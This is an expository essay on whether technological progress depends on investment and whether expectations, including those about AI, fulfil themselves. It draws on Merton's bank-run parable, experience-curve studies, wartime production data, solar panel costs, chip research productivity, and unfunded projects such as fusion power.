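# Does technology advance only when people invest in it, and do expectations of AI progress fulfil themselves?

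## What it means for progress to depend on effort and on expectation

Technological progress is improvement in what tools, machines and methods can do, or in how cheaply they do it. It takes money and labour, but historians and sociologists of technology disagree about how much control funders and workers have over it. Investors who expect a technology to improve may pay for the research that improves it, and the improvement then seems to prove them right. Some analysts think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing partly in this way.

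Other people hold that progress comes whatever anyone decides. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, asks whether they think that funding, the cost of inputs and regulation have no effect on how fast a technology develops, or that these do have an effect but nobody in a position to use it will ever want to. The first view is a claim about how research works, while the second is a claim about politics. Someone who says that nobody will ever cut funding, for example, has already granted that research needs the money.

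### Three claims about effort

The claim that technology advances because people invest in it may mean that effort is necessary, so the technology does not improve without money and labour. It may mean that effort is sufficient, so enough money and labour will improve the technology. Or it may mean that people invest because they expect the improvement, and would not have invested otherwise.

Penicillin is a fair example of technology needing effort to advance. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, as Grace pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The discovery cured almost nobody in those eleven years, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

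The same story does not support the claim that effort is sufficient. Penicillin worked because that mould happens to make a substance that kills bacteria without harming the patient. If chemists had spent the same years on a mould that makes no such substance, they would have ended up with no drug. The parallel in AI is compute, the processing power that developers need to build and run AI systems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call compute necessary but not sufficient for capability.

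Even if effort is sufficient for progress, so that every million spent on batteries reliably makes them a little better, progress may not depend on expectation. Someone could leave a fortune to battery research, with a will that obliges the trustees to spend the income every year whether or not anybody believes that batteries will improve. People may also invest in a technology because they expect it to improve, and find that it doesn't.

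### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) starts from a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton's concept is narrower. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" that changes how people behave, and the new behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true".

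His example is an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is solvent and has plenty of assets it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, men from the local factories queue at the tellers' windows, although their employers do not usually pay them until Saturday. A rumour has gone round that the bank is insolvent. Each depositor who believes it hurries to take out his savings, the queue grows, and the longer queue frightens more depositors. By the close of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent, so the rumour, which was false when it started, has become true.

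Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. Self-fulfilling predictions also lead to what he calls a "reign of error", in which the person who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that he was right all along. When a forecast comes true, it is hard for an observer to tell whether the forecaster foresaw the outcome or helped to cause it.

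Expectations fulfil themselves more easily for a bank than for a technology, however. Biggs (2011) observes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that a bank by definition lacks the cash to repay all its depositors at once. If enough people withdraw their money, the bank must fail, so the only open question is whether the belief that it will fail spreads. A technology may still not work even if everyone believes in it and pays for it.

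Merton's word "false" also fits technology badly. The rumour about the Last National was false on Wednesday morning, and an auditor could have shown it. A forecast that a certain machine will exist in ten years is not false in that sense when someone makes it, because its truth may depend on what people do next. Biggs runs into the same difficulty with other examples, such as a crowd that turns violent after the police charge it, so he writes of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". He calls a belief arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality.

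### The test of what would have happened otherwise

Biggs describes the process in steps. A teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, so she gives him harder work and more encouragement, and as a result he does well. The rival explanation is that the pupil was gifted from the start, the teacher noticed, and he would have done well anyway. The teacher's belief and the pupil's marks are the same under both explanations, so telling them apart requires asking how he would have done if the teacher had thought him mediocre.

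We can use the same question to sort forecasts about technology. When people believed a forecast and acted on it, we can ask what would have happened if nobody had believed it.

| | Without the belief, the event happens | Without the belief, the event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **With the belief, the event happens** | Merely correct forecast | Self-fulfilling forecast |
| **With the belief, the event does not happen** | Self-defeating forecast | Merely wrong forecast |

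A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people acted on it, and would not have come true otherwise. A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it. Merton, who mentions it only in a footnote, calls it the "suicidal prophecy". Suppose a ministry predicts a shortage of nurses in five years. Students read the prediction and enrol in nursing schools, and five years later there are enough nurses. The forecast was wrong, although it was a good account of what would have happened if everyone had ignored it.

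Technology forecasts usually include a date, and whether a forecast is self-fulfilling can depend on that date. If a device would have appeared in 2050 without any enthusiasm, and enthusiasm brings it forward to 2035, then the forecast "this device will exist by 2035" was self-fulfilling, while "this device will exist one day" would have come true anyway. Much of the disagreement about whether people can affect progress may arise because some people are thinking about whether a technology will ever exist and others about when.

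Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the process and think their belief simply reflected the facts. He therefore excludes driving on the left in Britain, since drivers know that they do it only because everyone else does. The condition seems too strict for technology. An investor may know that her own money helps a forecast come true, and the forecast may still be one that would have failed without such money.

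The test is hard to apply, as the bank run itself shows. Economic historians have studied American banks before federal deposit insurance, and Biggs's review of their work casts doubt on the parable. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail permanently. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Biggs places Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic began. Solvent banks could get through because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept confidence in them. Many of the frightened depositors were probably right about their bank.

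Research on schools also shows that beliefs can fulfil themselves, but it is far from showing that they commonly do. When experimenters persuaded teachers, early in the year, that certain pupils had unusual promise, about 63 per cent of those pupils later scored above the other group's median on an IQ test, which is a modest effect. In ordinary classrooms, however, teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier results, which leaves less room for false beliefs to affect performance.

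### Determinism and its opponents

Technological determinism is the view that technologies develop along a path that human choices barely alter. Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some earlier scholars even treated technology as a force with its own agency and humans as passive. Much of the view's appeal comes from long, regular trends, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

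The opposing view is called social constructivism or the social shaping of technology. Its supporters hold that people's interests, ideas and conflicts determine which technologies exist and what form they take. *The social shaping of technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) collects work by writers who argue that social context affects technology "at a fundamental level".

Determinists and their opponents can agree that technological progress takes effort and still disagree about whether people could have withheld that effort. A determinist can say that somebody will always supply it, perhaps because, as Dafoe argues, military and economic competition leaves rivals little choice. If so, an accurate forecast of a technology does not fulfil itself, since the money would have come without the forecast. Grace doubts that the pressure is so strong. She lists valuable technologies that people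 have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, and guesses that "people make real choices about technology".

### The loop and the evidence it needs

Expectation, investment and progress can form a loop. People expect a technology to improve; some of them put money or working years into it; it improves; and the people who see the improvement expect more. Sarma and colleagues describe such a loop in AI. Optimistic forecasts, they write, drive funding and attract talent, which may speed development, while pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment and slow it. They illustrate the point with the history of computer chips and offer no measurement of the effect in AI. (Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of human researchers who checked it.)

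An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, typically by running the model on large amounts of data and changing the numbers to reduce its errors. This takes a great deal of compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day; Dafoe calls "frontier" almost a term of art for large models such as Google's Gemini.

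Many of the boldest forecasts are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, so a prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain year means little unless the forecaster defines it. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other forecasters use different definitions, and the choice greatly affects the predicted date. In a 2023 survey led by Grace, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

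How much the loop matters depends on its strength, and Grace complains that people who think about AI risk habitually assume that any feedback loop must be arbitrarily strong. Suppose that a rise in expectations leads, after one turn of the loop, to a further rise *k* times as large. The total rise is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + … times the original one. If *k* is 0.5, the total is twice the original rise. The total grows without limit only if *k* is 1 or more. *k* is the product of three quantities: how strongly investment responds to expectation, how strongly progress responds to investment, and how strongly expectation responds to progress. If any of them is zero, so is *k*. Real loops will not be this neat, but in one possibly comparable case, the effects of teachers' expectations seem to fade over later school years.

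Finding that optimists spend more does not show that expectations cause investment, because a good product can raise both forecasts and budgets without the forecasts affecting the budgets. The belief may also be an excuse for something people did for other reasons. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main application, in which white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they believed them less intelligent. He suspects that the belief was more a rationalisation for hatred and fear than the cause of the behaviour. Similarly, a company that tells its shareholders about the coming age of AI might have bought the same chips because it feared a rival. The ideal evidence is an experiment that changes only people's beliefs. Without one, researchers can look for a historical accident that had a similar effect, or use data over time. Studies of schools used teachers' expectations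 to predict later results while controlling for earlier results. An equivalent study of technology would use forecasts to predict later spending while controlling for how good the technology was when people made the forecasts.

Measuring how investment affects progress requires an estimate of how much improvement an extra unit of money or labour produces. That estimate may get causation backwards, because a field that is already advancing attracts money. A sample that leaves out failures will also make spending look far more reliable than it is.

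To establish that progress raises expectations, the evidence must show that people became more hopeful because the technology improved, since they can become more hopeful for other reasons. In Boston in 1920, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50 per cent return in 45 days from trading international postal coupons, which he never attempted. By January, seventeen people had put in about a hundred dollars each. Ponzi paid them out of later investors' deposits, they told their friends, and the sums invested quadrupled each month until some 20,000 people invested in July. Investors were confident because they had seen the cash, but no productive business had earned it. Rising share prices and new funding rounds are therefore poor evidence that a technology has improved, and one has to measure the technology itself to find out.

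## How production and research effort improve a technology

Economists usually judge a technology by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a watt of solar panel or a tonne of aluminium. This measure is crude, since a modern transistor performs quite differently from one made in 1970, and a car can become safer without becoming cheaper. But cost records for many products go back decades, and researchers can use them to study whether costs fell because of more production, more research, or something else.

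### Two curves that fit the same data

Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists now apply the rule to many products and call it the experience curve, or Wright's law:

c = aQ^(−w)

Here *c* is the cost of a unit, *Q* is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^(−w) = 0.8, which gives *w* ≈ 0.32. AI researchers fit curves of this form, called power laws, to the errors a model makes as its compute grows.

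The rival rule is a time trend. The cost falls by a fixed percentage a year, whatever anyone makes or spends:

c = be^(−mt)

In this formula, *t* is the number of years, *b* is the starting cost and *m* is the rate of decline. Many economists call the formula a generalised Moore's law, after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

A government considering whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know whether the experience curve or the time trend is right. If the experience curve is right, buying more panels now makes later panels cheaper, whereas under the time trend the price falls anyway and the government can wait.

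Past costs are seldom enough to distinguish the experience curve from a time trend. Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt). Substituting this into the experience curve gives c = aQ₀^(−w)e^(−wgt), which is a time trend with *m* = *wg*. Both rules therefore fit equally well for any product whose cumulative output grows steadily.

If a product's cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that output doubles every two years, its cost falls by 10.6 per cent a year. The experience curve and the time trend both fit that decline perfectly. If sales then slow so that cumulative output doubles only every four years, the experience curve predicts a fall of 5.4 per cent a year, while the time trend still predicts 10.6 per cent. A product that cost $100 when sales slowed will cost $57 ten years later if the experience curve is right and $33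 if the time trend is right. Researchers can tell the two rules apart only if they find products whose cumulative output began to grow faster or slower.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried to rank the rules by how well they forecast. They collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each rule only to data from before some past date, then compared its forecast with what happened. The experience curve forecast best, but the time trend was nearly as accurate. The differences between rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies.

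The algebra above, which they credit to earlier work by Sahal, explains this, because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They also tried a rule that combined experience with a time trend, but dropped it because it forecast the future badly, though it fitted the past well. They acknowledge that their database has too few products with uneven output to separate the two explanations.

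The sample also leaves out most failures, because a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data to be included.

Later tests gave similar results. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from the time trend alone. They treated cost as falling at a steady average rate with random shocks, and found that they could estimate in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules directly and found that the experience curve did only slightly better than the time trend. The two rules also tended to err in the same direction and by similar amounts on the same product.

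A forecaster who uses the experience curve must also estimate future production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, projects that the cost of carrying a kilogram to orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The projection assumes that the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3 per cent a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. If demand for satellites stops growing, the curve implies that launch costs will take longer to fall that far. The slope of the curve can also change, and the study finds signs that around 2010 costs began to fall faster per doubling.

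### When falling costs cause the production

Even when an experience curve fits the data perfectly, lower costs may have caused the rise in cumulative output, rather than the reverse. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so producers make more. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) restates a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how badly this effect can mislead.

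Suppose that cost falls by *h* a year for reasons unconnected with production, and by a further *w* per cent for each one per cent rise in cumulative output. At unchanged prices, demand would grow by *d* a year. Each one per cent fall in price adds ε per cent to demand. If price equals cost and everything grows steadily, an economist who fits an ordinary experience curve will estimate its exponent as

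(h + wd) / (d + εh)

and this equals the true *w* only if *h* is zero. Now let production teach nobody anything, so *w* = 0. Let cost fall by 5 per cent a year anyway, let demand grow by 10 per cent a year at unchanged prices, and set ε at 1. The economist will find an exponent of one third, or a fall of about 21 per cent per doubling. That is close to the figure Wright found for aeroplanes, in an industry where experience has no effect at all.

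Studies of individuals avoid the problem of reverse causation. Psychologists who time people rolling cigars or reading upside-down text find that they get faster with practice, following a power law, and the added speed is unlikely to have caused the practice. For whole industries, economists need a case in which buyers wanted more for reasons other than price.

### The wartime test

Lafond and colleagues found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what the battlefield required. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose fast and then levelled off or fell, so it lacked the steady growth that makes the two rules look alike.

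Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout, so costs followed the total number of cars built. If they had depended on monthly output, they should have risen again when production slowed.

The researchers assembled three datasets and jointly estimated the effects of experience and a common time trend. The percentages per doubling below come from their estimated exponents.

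| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of total cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The version that Lafond and colleagues published in 2022 keeps the earlier conclusion that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. Experience explains between 40 and 67 per cent of the decline, depending on the data.

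The upper end of that range is probably too high. It comes from labour hours, which a factory can cut by spending money on more machines. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the standard American wartime cargo vessels, found that much of what had looked like learning came from extra capital equipment. The contract prices are weak evidence because the effect of experience in them disappears when each branch of the War Department is allowed its own time trend. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much of each product firms had made before the war, although Lafond and colleagues could get the time trend's share above about 70 per cent only with implausible guesses.

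The war separates the effect of effort from that of expectation reasonably well. The army bought aeroplanes because it needed them, and would have bought them even if everyone had expected the next one to cost as much as the last. The separation is incomplete because government negotiators often used Wright's law to predict a contractor's future costs. If they set prices from those predictions, prices may have followed the curve partly for that reason. Renegotiation against actual costs limited this effect, and the effect could not have changed the labour hours.

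Economists call the time trend here "exogenous", which means only that the improvement did not depend on how many units of that particular product had been made. The trend would include better machine tools, better-trained workers and government-funded research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for each product, and they note that military research grew very fast in these years. Up to half or more of the decline came without extra experience of the product, but it may still have depended on extra effort.

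### What experience consists of

"Experience" may also be a misleading name for what happens as output grows. Workers may learn from repetition, but a growing market also funds bigger factories and research departments. Separating these effects requires examining the product in detail to see what changed.

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) studied why the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation for the cost in terms of physical quantities and prices, then calculated how much each contributed to the fall. Over that period, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8 to 15.2 per cent, the thickness of the silicon wafers fell from 500 to 180 micrometres, and the share of output that passed inspection rose from 75 to 95 per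 cent. A typical factory's capacity grew from one megawatt of panels a year to a thousand.

The next step was to assign each change to a kind of activity. A change counted as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning-by-doing if it came gradually from routine manufacturing. On this basis, research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning-by-doing for 7 per cent. Economies of scale mattered little before 2001 but were almost as important as research and development afterwards.

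Classifying improvements as research or learning-by-doing involves judgement. Better use of silicon, for instance, counts as research, though factory workers may have contributed to it. Still, learning-by-doing would have to be several times larger to be the main cause, so the popular view that panels got cheaper simply because workers had made a lot of them looks wrong.

Solar panels have nevertheless followed an experience curve closely since the 1970s, with costs falling about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubled. Growing sales can lower costs even if practice does little, because they pay for larger factories and give firms a reason to do research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, produced about 60 per cent of the fall in costs. They assume that private firms did half the research and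 that it worked as well as public research. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would be roughly a third.

### Costs that rose with experience

The next doubling may not help, however. Nuclear power stations are the best-known counterexample. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of the French programme found that the inflation-adjusted cost of building a unit of capacity rose substantially over the life of the programme, which he called "negative learning". France should have been a good place to learn, because it made decisions centrally, standardised its reactors and kept its regulations stable.

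Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus replied in 2016 with the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they had fallen. They argued that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their figures leave out the interest that builders pay during construction, so they understate the cost of slow projects in particular.

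On either account, the French and American builders did not get the steady fall in costs that an experience curve predicts. They may still have learned a good deal, but a later reactor can be larger and have to meet stricter safety rules, so the thousandth unit of capacity may not be the same product as the hundredth. The wartime products suited the experience curve partly because factories mass-produced fixed designs. Even among those products, prices rose in the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods, such as clothing, that American industry had made in large quantities long before the war.

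### Research effort and its falling yield

The experience curve treats research as something that comes along with production. We can also look at research directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of improvement per researcher. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers will improve a technology by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number will double that percentage.

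Computer chips have kept improving at a steady rate only with a growing research effort. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. To estimate how many researchers the industry's research spending could have hired, Bloom and colleagues divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average pay of men with university degrees. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose eighteenfold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly every ten years.

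The figure depends on whose research is counted. If each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, effort rose eightfold. If only Intel and its rival AMD are counted, it rose 352-fold, but that is mostly because two small firms became large ones; Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Even an eightfold rise in effort implies that research productivity fell substantially.

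Research productivity has fallen outside chipmaking too. In raising crop yields, it fell by about 5 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has been stable or has slowed.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, objects that exponential growth is a strange thing to treat as normal. A chip that has already doubled in density more than twenty times must gain millions of times as many transistors in its next doubling as it gained in its first, so it is perhaps unsurprising that this takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder" in the paper's title, but it doesn't change the practical finding that the industry needed ever more researchers to keep up its pace.

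If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, growth in chip density would have slowed to about 9 per cent a year by 2014. This estimate assumes that research productivity depends only on how dense chips have already become, and that it falls with density just fast enough to match the historical record. Density would have risen about 1,100-fold since 1971, compared with about three million-fold at the historical rate of doubling. These figures are only an illustration, since other things may have affected research productivity. Simply dividing 35 per cent by 18 gives growth of about 2 per cent a year by 2014, which is too low because a smaller workforce would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. On the assumptions behind the 9 per cent estimate, most of the improvement depended on the industry's continually hiring more researchers, though a workforce of constant size would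 still have achieved a good deal.

### Does the money cause the research results?

Bloom and colleagues' equation is an accounting identity, so it would hold even if firms had hired researchers only because chips were already improving. Testing whether research funding causes progress requires a field that received extra money for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

Rigidities in the grant review rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the United States, gave some research areas more money than others for arbitrary reasons. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these differences to estimate the effect of funding, tracing grants to later patents by private firms. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents. NBER's summary, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*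 (2015), gives 3.1, so the estimate changed between versions. Patents are a poor measure of improvements in health, and the study is better evidence that research money has an effect than of how large the effect is.

World War II was a much bigger shock. The American government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed over 2,200 research contracts with firms and universities and spent roughly $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). Using data on all the inventions the office funded, Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that the contracts led to clusters of technology firms around the country, and that places with contracts had more high-tech start-ups and jobs until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted because firms and skilled people gained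 from being near one another, so early spending made later work in the same place more productive.

Some of this wartime research may well be sitting inside the time trend that Lafond and colleagues estimated for the same years.

### How much effort explains

A technology can also improve through work done for other purposes. For a long time, the solar industry made its panels from silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected as too impure, and it borrowed their methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most 23 per cent of the fall in cost. Somebody paid for those developments, but the spending does not appear in solar budgets. Spillovers of this kind therefore make a technology's progress look less dependent on effort than it is.

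However, help from other fields doesn't explain away the fall in chip makers' research productivity. If that help had been growing, their productivity would have appeared to rise.

The answer depends on whose effort we count. In the wartime data, making more of a product explains about half the fall in its cost. In the solar data, production and research together explain most of the fall, and the outside help also came from people's effort. None of this evidence shows a technology improving for decades without anyone working on it or on related technologies. The time trend is a decent forecasting rule because effort has usually grown steadily, but it gives no reason to think that progress would continue if people stopped working.

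In the loop from expectation to investment to progress, the link from investment to progress appears to be real in most of the cases researchers have studied, but investors have to keep putting in more to get the same percentage improvement. On the wartime estimates, doubling a product's total output to date cuts its cost by 4 to 14 per cent, and the next doubling requires twice as many units. The chip industry multiplied its research effort by 18, and its growth rate stayed the same.

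## Expected technologies that did not arrive

The cost records that economists use to study progress leave out most failures. To find out whether money is enough to produce a technology, we also have to look at technologies that well-informed people expected by a certain date but did not get.

Some expected technologies did not arrive because funders never supplied the money or withdrew it halfway. Funders paid for others and got less than they had hoped for, and governments or scientists blocked work on others. The reason matters because if nobody paid for a technology, its absence cannot show whether paying would have worked.

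### Fusion power

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), to get useful power from fusion, engineers must heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius, keep the reaction going until it has released more energy than went in, and convert that energy into a usable form such as electricity. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms, and it must stay away from the walls of its container. The tokamak, a widely used design, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber.

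American physicists began working on fusion in secret in 1951. The plasma proved much harder to contain than they had hoped, as Dean (2004) recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Soviet researchers reported far better results with a tokamak in the late 1960s. A few years later the oil crisis made Congress keen on new sources of energy, and for a time Congress gave the programme more money than the administration had requested.

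In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran American energy research, published its proposal for reaching a demonstration fusion reactor, a plant close enough to a commercial one to show electricity companies what they would be buying. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gave a different date for the reactor at each of five levels of funding.

| Level of funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
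|---|---|---|
| Basic research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly would not have saved money, because laboratories have to pay staff and run their machines every year until the reactor is ready. Operating costs would have been $10.1 billion in the moderately expanding programme and $8.3 billion in the accelerated one. Only the fastest programme would have cost much more, mainly because it would have built more large machines at once.

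Congress endorsed something close to the aggressive programme. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980, called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort and a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Nobody carried it out, and Ronald Reagan, who became president three months after the signing, declared the energy crisis over. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) wrote that energy and economic circumstances had changed and that its priorities had to change too.

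The aggressive fusion programme required $755 million for 1982, in 1978 dollars. According to Rowberg (2000) in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the Reagan administration asked Congress for $460 million, which after inflation was worth less than half of what the planners wanted. For 1990 they had wanted $746 million, but the actual budget was $318 million, worth roughly a quarter of that after inflation. Congress then cut fusion funding from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. It told the department to stop working towards a reactor by a set date and concentrate on the science, and it ordered the closure of the largest American tokamak.

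Dean chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral witness. But Rowberg, writing for Congress's research service, also describes large cuts. He adds that the Reagan administration cut many other energy programmes immediately but kept asking for more fusion money until its request for 1986.

### Would the money have worked?

The 1976 fusion plan projected that low funding would produce no reactor and that high funding would produce one. The government never provided the high funding, so the second projection remains untested. The plan therefore can't prove that fusion is late for lack of money, though people often cite it as proof.

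Suppose someone in 1976 thought the aggressive budget had an even chance of producing a reactor by 1998, and a much smaller budget had no chance. The government then provided the smaller budget, and there was no reactor. That would have happened whether or not the aggressive budget would have been enough, so this person should still put the aggressive budget's chance of success at one half.

The planners were more careful than many people who cite them. They made the aggressive programme conditional on adequate progress. If officials decided in 1979 to wait for better information before choosing the next machine, the reactor could slip from 1998 to 2004. If the tokamak experiments went badly, the plan called only for a reassessment in 1982, with no next machine. ERDA's staff also warned that a faster programme could be riskier, because engineers would have to design each machine before they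 had learned enough from the last one. A larger budget could reduce that risk by paying for more work in parallel, but the staff did not think they could calculate which effect would be larger.

They listed 21 problems, of which only four were about the physics of the plasma. The rest included finding materials for the reactor, handling tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel) and building the "blanket" that surrounds the plasma and captures its energy. All three were still on the Department of Energy's list of main challenges in its October 2025 road map. This could mean that nobody funded the work or that the problems are very hard, and I don't think the list alone makes either explanation more likely.

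Even if the planners had built a working demonstration reactor on time, it might not have led to a fusion industry, because electricity companies might not have wanted to copy it. By the early 1990s many scientists were criticising the tokamak as too complicated and probably too expensive to run as a power station.

Physicists still made considerable progress with the smaller budgets. By the mid-1990s, American and European tokamaks had produced more than ten million watts of fusion power, although only for a few seconds, and had come close to getting as much energy out of the plasma as they put in. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a pellet of fuel and got more energy from the reaction than the lasers had delivered. The reaction lasted less than a billionth of a second, and the comparison leaves out most of the electricity the lasers used. The facility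 exists mainly for nuclear weapons research, so some of the progress towards fusion power came from a military budget.

Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won't Solve the Climate Crisis* objects that the American government has invested heavily in nuclear power for 75 years "with only modest gains to show". Nuclear research received 48 per cent of federal spending on energy research between 1948 and 2018. But that figure combines fusion with fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in ordinary nuclear power stations, so it is weak evidence about what a large fusion budget would have achieved.

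Private fusion companies may now provide a better test. They raised $2.2 billion in 2025 and nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey in which most of them expected a commercially viable plant by 2035, and some expected one before 2030. No project has yet met all three conditions for useful fusion power.

Public funding for fusion is still uneven. The main federal fusion programme had $790 million in 2025, which after inflation is less than the aggressive plan allotted for 1977. Axios reported in *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) that in April 2026 a federal agency was preparing to announce $135 million for fusion over 18 months, its largest ever investment in fusion, while President Trump sought to cut other parts of the fusion budget. Two months later the Department of Energy released another road map for commercial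 fusion. Marshall (2026) notes in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the administration's budget for the following year would cut fusion funding by about $40 million.

### Mars and the supersonic airliner

Someone born in 1890 could have seen cars replace horses, the first aeroplanes, nuclear power and, at 79, men walking on the Moon. *Nuclear Fusion*, an essay on why people keep expecting fusion soon, points out that anyone could extrapolate from that progress to fusion power and colonies on Mars.

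In 1969, Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Moon rocket, proposed using nuclear rockets to land a crew on Mars in the early 1980s. A nuclear rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor and gets roughly twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as a chemical rocket. American engineers had already run several of these engines on test stands in Nevada. President Nixon approved the space shuttle instead, the government ended the engine programme in 1973, and nobody has yet gone to Mars.

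Lack of money explains well why the rocket never flew, because the engine worked on the ground and the engineers stopped work when their funding ended. It explains less fully why nobody landed on Mars. Nobody in 1969 had shown that a crew could survive a journey of two years or more, or land a heavy craft in the thin Martian air. Even a funded programme would have had to solve those problems.

Von Braun's forecast also assumed that the spending would continue. The United States had paid for the Moon landing as part of a contest with the Soviet Union, and NASA's budget was already falling by the time the country won. Forecasters who extrapolated from past achievements did not ask whether the government would have the same reason to pay for the next one.

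Supersonic passenger flight comes closer to an experiment, because one government stopped funding it while two others continued. In the 1960s American officials expected supersonic airliners to take over long routes, and Boeing won the contract to design one. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after arguments about cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France continued to fund Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

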